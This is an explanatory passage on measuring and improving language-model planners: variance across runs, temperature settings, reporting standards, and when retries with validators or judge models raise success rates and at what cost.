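Claude's average was eight points higher than DeepSeek's, almost entirely because Claude solved queries more consistently across runs. The two models solved almost the same number of queries at least once.

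Both parts of the formula, the achievement rate and the consistency, depend on the number of runs. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five runs and an 88% chance in twenty. More runs therefore tend to raise the achievement rate and lower the consistency, so these figures are comparable between two studies only if both used the same number of runs.

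### Few runs and few tasks

Repeating a test shows how much the model varies on those particular tasks. It doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. A simple formula separates the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose the n tasks are a random sample from a larger set, and the model solves task i with probability pᵢ on each run. With R runs per task, the standard error of the success rate is

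√((V + W/R) / n),

where V is the variance of pᵢ across tasks and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures variation between runs. More runs reduce only the part that comes from W. More tasks reduce both parts.

Khurana's results for DeepSeek give rough values for V and W. A query with a two-to-one split over three runs contributes 1/3 to the estimate of W and a query with three identical results contributes nothing, so 22 splits in 100 queries make W about 0.073. By itself, that would produce a standard deviation between runs of 2.7 points, close to the 2.3 that Khurana measured. V is about 0.164. The formula then gives these standard errors:

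| Test | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 4.9 |
| 100 tasks, three runs each | 4.3 |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | 4.0 |
| 300 tasks, one run each | 2.8 |

Three runs of 100 tasks take about as much compute as one run of 300 tasks, but the larger set of tasks gives a much more precise estimate. Repeated runs are most useful when new tasks are hard to find or when the goal is to measure reliability.

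With one run per task, V + W equals p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average success rate. This is the variance used in the standard formula for a proportion, so an ordinary confidence interval, such as the 4% to 38% for the NL2Plan baseline, already allows for variation between runs.

But ten runs of the same 15 tasks should not be treated as 150 separate tasks. If the success rate stayed at 13%, the interval would appear to shrink to between 9% and 20%, even though the study still had only 15 tasks. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) avoids a similar mistake by averaging the three test episodes within each of its ten random seeds before calculating the uncertainty. It reports intervals across seeds partly because the model provider's output varies even with a fixed seed.

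Some designs mix the two sources of variation. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) ran 50 trials per experiment, each with a new seed for both the objects' starting positions and the model's text generation. This is a sound way to compare planners, but it can't show how much of the variation came from the model. Running the model several times from each set of starting positions would show that.

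Comparing two prompts on the same tasks removes much of the uncertainty caused by differences in task difficulty, so variation between runs matters more. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested planning methods on 233 disaster-response tasks and published a single score for each combination of model and method. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.39% with tree of thoughts, its best method, and 72.53% with chain of thought. The gap is only two tasks, so a second run could easily reverse the order.

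McNemar's test compares two methods task by task. It can give a fair result from single runs because chance differences between runs are equally likely to favour either method. But these differences also make a real difference between the methods harder to detect, and averaging several runs would make it easier.

### Why lowering the temperature is a poor fix

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero didn't make results more stable, though researchers sometimes do it for that reason. The table shows their results over ten runs with R2E-Gym, one of the two sets of tools. The "usual" temperature is the one each model's developers suggest.

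| Model | Usual temperature | Tasks solved at usual temperature (%) | Standard deviation | Tasks solved at zero (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 1.7 |

The standard deviation didn't fall for any of the models. DeepSWE-preview also solved far fewer tasks at temperature zero, and with the other set of tools its score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. A baseline run at temperature zero could therefore be unfairly weak, and the effect varies by model.

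Even perfectly deterministic runs wouldn't make the estimate more accurate. If a model solves each of 100 tasks half of the time at temperature 1, ten runs per task give a standard error of 1.6 points. If at temperature zero it always solves 50 of the tasks and always fails the rest, all ten runs give the same score, but the standard error is 5 points, because the score still depends on which tasks happened to be in the test. In the formula, lowering the temperature has moved the variation from W, which repeated runs can reduce, to V, which they can't.

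It makes more sense to test a model at the temperature people will use and average over several runs than to test it at temperature zero. Temperature zero is still reasonable for a system that will run that way, or for finding the cause of a bug.

### What a report should state

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed rules for reporting studies of language models. To show why such rules are necessary, it cites a review of 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Of the 18 papers that used OpenAI models and shared their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five papers' results were fully reproduced.

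Their guidelines, last revised in June 2026, require the exact model version, the date of the study and every setting the researchers chose. They also recommend saving the raw outputs, repeating experiments and reporting the spread of results, and they warn against treating temperature zero as a guarantee of reproducibility. Most of this applies directly to planning, but planning reports should also describe the validator.

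| Item | What to state | Why it matters for planning |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The full name with any date, or a checksum for an open model | "GPT-4" has referred to several models |
| Date | When the runs took place | A provider can change its servers without renaming the model |
| Settings | Temperature, seed, reasoning effort and token limits, including defaults, plus the complete prompt | Any of these can change the success rate |
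| Number of runs | Runs per task, and the reason for that number | A single run can't show variation |
| Spread | The score of every run and the number of tasks whose verdict changed | Stable totals can hide many changes |
| Raw outputs | Every response, including unreadable ones | Other researchers can check the plans after the model is gone |
| Validator | Its name and version, the PDDL files, and how a script extracts each plan | The same response can pass with one script and fail with another |

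Earlier planning studies meet some of these standards. Kojima and colleagues named their models and gave the months in which they ran the GPT-3 experiments. Gestrin and colleagues published their prompts and plans, but identified the model only as the default GPT-4. Armony and colleagues report using temperature zero where a model allowed it, 0.1 where the setting had to be above zero, and the default for recent models with no temperature setting. Their comparison therefore mixes temperatures, but readers can take this into account. The 16,000 plans they expected amount to one per combination of model, prompt and problem, so their results can't show how often a second attempt would have been judged differently.

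Baltes and colleagues suggest calculating how many runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size, or adding runs until the average and spread stabilize, rather than setting a fixed number. Three runs are enough to show that results vary, but they give a very poor estimate of how much. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. With ten runs, it narrows to between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the measured value.

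## When does running the prompt again help?

Running the prompt again can raise the success rate only if a new run can produce a different plan and there is a way to recognise a valid one. Otherwise, either every attempt repeats the same mistake or there is no good way to choose among the results.

### What repeated attempts can add

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

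1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

This applies to a single task, but a success rate averages over tasks that may differ widely. GPT-4's zero-shot baseline solved 2 of the 15 tasks in the NL2Plan study. The three invented cases below all have that same average success rate, but repeated attempts help far more in some than in others.

| Chance of success per attempt | Solved in 1 attempt (%) | Solved within 5 (%) | Solved within 15 (%) |
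|---|---|---|---|
| 2/15 on every task | 13 | 51 | 88 |
| 1/2 on four tasks, zero on eleven | 13 | 26 | 27 |
| Certain on two tasks, zero on thirteen | 13 | 13 | 13 |

In the first case, five attempts solve 1 − (13/15)⁵, or about 51%, of the tasks. In the last case, they still solve 13%, because the 52 extra runs go to thirteen tasks that have no chance of success. For a given average success rate, five independent attempts solve the most tasks when every task has the same chance, so about 51% is the most they could achieve here.

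If a system produces the same plan for a task every time at temperature zero, it will either always solve that task or always fail it. Gestrin and colleagues suspected that their baseline behaved this way. Rounding differences between runs may still change a few plans, but retrying at temperature zero will usually add little.

The two ways to get different plans are to raise the temperature and to change the prompt, for example by adding the failed plan and an explanation of what was wrong with it.

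### Why taking the most common plan doesn't work

Self-consistency needs no validator because it takes the most common answer. Stechly and colleagues tried it on the 261 stacking problems, drawing five responses at a temperature of 0.7 and breaking ties at random. With the zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4-Turbo solved 18.3% of the problems, compared with 21% in a single run, a drop of about seven problems. Claude 3 Opus solved 11.8%, compared with 10.3%, a gain of about four.

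The model gave five different responses to most problems, so the vote was usually a random choice among five plans, which is no better than a single run at the same temperature. Stechly and colleagues suggest the responses varied because planning problems have many more possible answers than the multiple-choice questions in earlier tests of self-consistency.

The stacking problems should have suited voting well. Each has only one shortest valid plan, so correct responses would tend to agree, while wrong ones could differ in many ways. In five attempts, two identical correct plans would have beaten three different wrong ones. Voting still failed, probably because the models rarely found the valid plan twice.

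### What a validator adds

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared several ways of using GPT-4 repeatedly on the same 100 Blocksworld tasks and on 100 obfuscated ones. VAL checked the plans. In the last three rows, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and each new prompt included all its earlier plans and VAL's feedback on them.

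| Strategy | Blocksworld (%) | Mystery Blocksworld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 | 4 |
| Most common of 15 plans | 42 | 4 |
| Same prompt up to 15 times, until VAL accepts a plan | 68 | 9 |
| Same prompt up to 25 times, until VAL accepts a plan | 72 | 14 |
| Feedback: the plan is wrong | 60 | 10 |
| Feedback: the first error | 87 | 8 |
| Feedback: every error | 83 | 6 |

Fifteen attempts produced at least one valid plan for 68 of the Blocksworld tasks, but the most common plan was valid for only 42. Most of the benefit of repeated attempts therefore depended on a validator to pick out the valid plan.

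The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty. After 25 attempts, GPT-4 had still not solved 28 of the Blocksworld tasks. If it had a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt, 15 attempts would have been enough for practically all of them, so it must have had very little chance on many of those 28.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable validator, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. That fits their results on Mystery Blocksworld and on graph colouring, where 15 plain attempts did about as well as 15 rounds with feedback. But it doesn't fit their results on Blocksworld, where reporting the first error solved 27 more tasks than reporting only that the plan was wrong, and 19 more than plain repetition, which is too much to attribute to chance.

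Feedback can also make retries worthwhile at temperature zero. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 at that setting with one solved example in the prompt. It solved 40 of 100 Blocksworld tasks in one attempt. When told in the next prompt only that its plan was invalid, it solved 37 of 50 (74%), and when also given the first error VAL found, it solved 43 of 50 (86%). With samples this small, the difference between the two kinds of feedback could be due to chance. Both results are far above 40%, so changing the prompt was enough to produce new and often better plans.

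### The LLM-Modulo results

In an arrangement called LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes plans and an outside checker accepts them or sends them back with criticism. In a 2023 planning study by Valmeekam and colleagues, with VAL as the checker, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds of feedback and reached a valid plan for 82% of Blocksworld tasks, 70% of Logistics tasks and 10% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks. The successful Blocksworld and Logistics cases took between three and four rounds on average.

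*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a 2024 paper that sets out the approach, describes this as an improvement in performance to 82%. That understates the result, because each figure comes from 50 tasks that GPT-4 had already failed. GPT-4 solved 34% of all Blocksworld tasks on its first attempt. If the 50 failures were typical, solving 82% of the remaining 66% would bring the total to about 88%. The result was also 88% in the separate 2023 test, which started with fresh tasks and had VAL in the loop. The same calculation gives about 74% for Logistics.

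The checker can be something other than VAL. For travel planning, the LLM-Modulo researchers wrote a separate program to check each requirement, such as the budget or the variety of attractions. Within 10 rounds, the success rate was about six times that of the baselines, though these were very low.

VAL needs a PDDL description of the task, and anyone who has one can run a classical planner instead of prompting again. Retries guided by a validator make more sense when a planner runs out of time, or when a program that checks plans is easier to write than a complete model of the task.

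### What the validator should report

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested which parts of the feedback help. Two small models played 50 simple text games, each with three rooms and a goal two steps away. In each game, the model wrote a plan of up to four commands and a program ran it, with four attempts in total. Decoding was greedy, so plans changed between attempts mainly because the prompt had changed.

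| Feedback after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (of 50) | Llama-3.1-8B (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| The error message alone | 14 | 8 |
| Where the plan failed and the command it used there | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus the commands allowed at that point, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus the allowed commands, in named fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all the improvement came from listing the allowed commands. In one game, the model tried to open a chest that was already open. The bare error message indicated only that the command was not admissible. Given a list of the 12 allowed commands, the model made a new plan, took a spork from the chest and won the game.

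Such a list reveals more of the solution in a small game than it would in a long plan. When the goal is only two steps away, one of the 12 commands may well be the winning move, whereas a legal move in Blocksworld can lead in the wrong direction. VAL doesn't provide such a list, but a program could easily add one, and a test on Blocksworld would show whether it helps there too.

Replanning after a failure also helps more recent models. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, a 2026 study of planning for machines with several components, sent failures back to the language model so it could plan again. The full system succeeded 76.4% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 81.4% with Qwen3.7-Plus and 87.9% with GPT-5. A version that never replanned was the fastest but had the lowest success rate with all three models. A version with simpler feedback had the second-lowest.

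### Diminishing returns

The first few retries usually help most, because they solve the tasks the model already had a good chance of solving. In the comparison by Stechly and colleagues, going from one attempt to 15 solved 28 more Blocksworld tasks, or two per extra attempt. Going from 15 to 25 solved only four more.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why progress slows with repeated attempts. On any single task, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt. Across a test, the average improves more slowly because the model has very little chance of solving some of the tasks. The paper confirms both patterns with Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems.

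A simple example shows how large the effect is. With a 50% chance on every task, only 1 task in 32 would remain unsolved after five attempts. If the chances were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would still be 50%, but the unsolved share after k attempts would be

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1/(k + 1).

That leaves one task in six after five attempts, and getting down to 1 in 32 would take 31.

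Extra attempts bring diminishing returns even when the model gets feedback. Ray and Goyal allowed up to eight attempts on a subset of 15 games. With only the error message as feedback, neither Qwen nor Llama solved more games in eight attempts than in four. When the feedback listed the allowed commands, Qwen went from 11 games solved to 12, and Llama from 9 to 11. *Prompt2Craft*, a 2025 system that designs small craft objects from parts, stops after two retries because early tests showed no significant gain from more.

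### What retries cost

Repeating the same prompt uses the same number of input tokens each time, but a prompt with feedback grows every round if it includes all the earlier failures. If the original prompt has 1,000 tokens, and each failed plan and its feedback add 500, fifteen plain attempts would use 15,000 input tokens and fifteen rounds with feedback would use 67,500.

Retries can still be worth their cost, because only the unsolved tasks need another round. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues ran o1-preview in a loop with a checker on five difficult sets of tasks. The costs per solved task below are calculated from their totals.

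| Task set | Solved directly (%) | Solved in the loop (%) | Rounds | Cost per solved task, direct | Cost per solved task, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Blocksworld | 23.65 | 98.2 | 7 | $2.00 | $1.29 |
| Sokoban | 12.7 | 43.6 | 7 | $6.13 | $8.47 |
| Graph colouring | 64 | 94 | 10 | $0.83 | $1.19 |
| Travel planning | 10 | 65 | 10 | $3.79 | $3.69 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4 | 15.5 | 4 | $16.41 | $17.27 |

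The cost per solved task fell by a third on hard Blocksworld and rose by more than a third on Sokoban, where the model used many rounds on tasks it never solved. The researchers stopped trip planning after four rounds, at a total cost of $535.

Because o1-preview ran at a temperature of 1, it would have produced new plans even without feedback. On hard Blocksworld, the feedback must still have helped, because seven independent attempts with an average success rate of 23.65% could have solved at most 85% of the tasks, which is below the actual result. On Sokoban, the corresponding limit is 61%, which is above the actual result, so the figures don't show whether feedback helped.

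A cheaper model with many retries can also beat a more expensive one. On a set of calendar-scheduling problems, GPT-4o-mini with a checker and up to 50 rounds solved 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini solved 94% for $2.70 in a single attempt. Prices and models have changed a lot since 2024, so anyone choosing now would have to repeat the comparison.

### Why NL2Plan can trigger its own retry

When zero-shot chain of thought failed in the NL2Plan study, it always returned an invalid plan, and nothing in the output showed that another attempt was needed. NL2Plan returned "No plan found" in two of its five failures. A program could detect that message and run NL2Plan again automatically, which Gestrin and colleagues suggested but did not test. A second run could also give a different result, since NL2Plan's task descriptions vary between runs.

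| Failed task | Main error in the task description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Household, medium | Did not use some of the facts that the domain needed | "No plan found" |
| Household, hard | Referred to an earlier version instead of writing everything out | "No plan found" |
| Tyreworld, hard | Recorded the boot of the car as already open | Invalid plan |
| ISR, medium | Recorded connections between points in one direction only | Invalid plan |
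| ISR, hard | Recorded connections between points in one direction only | Invalid plan |

Even if both retries had worked, NL2Plan would have solved only 12 of the 15 tasks, because the other three failures looked like successes. The planner guarantees only that a plan is valid for the PDDL it was given, so a plan that takes a tool out of a closed boot can be valid in the PDDL but fail in the real task.

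Retrying until the planner finds a plan may favour mistakes that make the task easier, such as leaving a precondition out of the PDDL, because the planner is then more likely to find a plan and end the retries. If the task is impossible, "no plan found" is the right answer, and a retry might replace it with a wrong one. Comparing the new PDDL with the original description before accepting a plan would reduce both risks.

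For the two Household tasks, a sensible first step would be a partial retry, in which NL2Plan keeps its domain description and rewrites only the initial state and the goal. The Tyreworld and ISR domain descriptions were themselves faulty, so those tasks would have needed a full run.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Without a reliable validator, extra attempts can do harm. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that a larger compute budget can't separate correct answers from wrong ones that pass the check. Suppose a checker accepts a valid plan with probability a and an invalid one with probability b, and the system stops at the first plan that the checker accepts. If the attempts are independent, the share of accepted plans that are valid is

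pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept a plan, but they don't make an accepted plan more trustworthy.

When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 check Blocksworld plans, it accepted 84.5% of the valid ones and 18.6% of the invalid ones. The table applies those rates to tasks of different difficulty.

| Chance that one attempt is valid (%) | Share of accepted plans that are valid (%) |
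|---|---|
| 40 | 75 |
| 13 | 41 |
| 4 | 16 |

If the model can't solve a task at all, such a checker would have a 64% chance of accepting an invalid plan within five attempts and a 95% chance within 15. When Valmeekam and colleagues let GPT-4 approve its own plans, 38 of the 92 plans it accepted were invalid.

These error rates also depend on the model that writes the plans. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong answers from stronger models passed fixed checks more often, so a checker tested with one model may be less reliable with another. It also warns against assuming that a majority vote among several judge models will solve the problem. If the judges tend to miss the same errors, adding more of them can make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

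### What to do without a validator

Even if nothing can confirm the whole plan, a short program may be able to check parts of it, such as whether a trip stays within budget or whether the plan names only real objects. Passing such checks doesn't prove that a plan is valid. In a programming example from Ray and Goyal, a model's answers to 15 exercises all passed the one visible test, but one answer failed the hidden tests. The checker had found nothing wrong with that answer, so it had no feedback to give that could have prompted a correction.

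A judge model can cover more. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, the best judge found 80% of the faulty steps in household plans, and 93% of the steps it flagged were faulty. It would therefore miss the fault in about one in five plans that have a single faulty step.

Before relying on a judge to choose among runs, researchers can use tasks with known answers to measure how often it misses a successful run. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) runs an agent three times on each task and compares two success rates. One counts a task if any of the three runs succeeded, and the other counts it only if the judge picked a successful run. A large gap means the agent often succeeds at least once but the judge picks a failed run.

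People can also check plans, but this makes a baseline result harder to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) raises the questions of who certifies the final answer when someone keeps prompting a model and whether the new prompts add knowledge about the problem. If a person says "try again" until the plan looks right, that person is the validator. If the prompts also explain how to fix the plan, the result no longer measures what the model can do by itself.

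### When a wrong plan is expensive

An invalid plan may waste only a few seconds in a simulator, but a robot that carries one out could break something. The more harm an invalid plan does, the more reliable the checker has to be. If an invalid plan does ten times as much harm as a valid plan does good, carrying out accepted plans is worthwhile only if more than 10 in 11 of them, or about 91%, are valid. With GPT-4's error rates as a checker, that would require tasks on which a single attempt already succeeds at least 69% of the time.

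All checking should happen before the first action, since a robot may not be able to undo what it has done. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), which studies agents that use software tools, a checker examines up to five candidate plans before the agent acts and returns a failure flag if it rejects all five. The agent in that study then continued without an approved plan so that the researchers could score its actions. Where mistakes are serious, the system should instead stop and call in a person.
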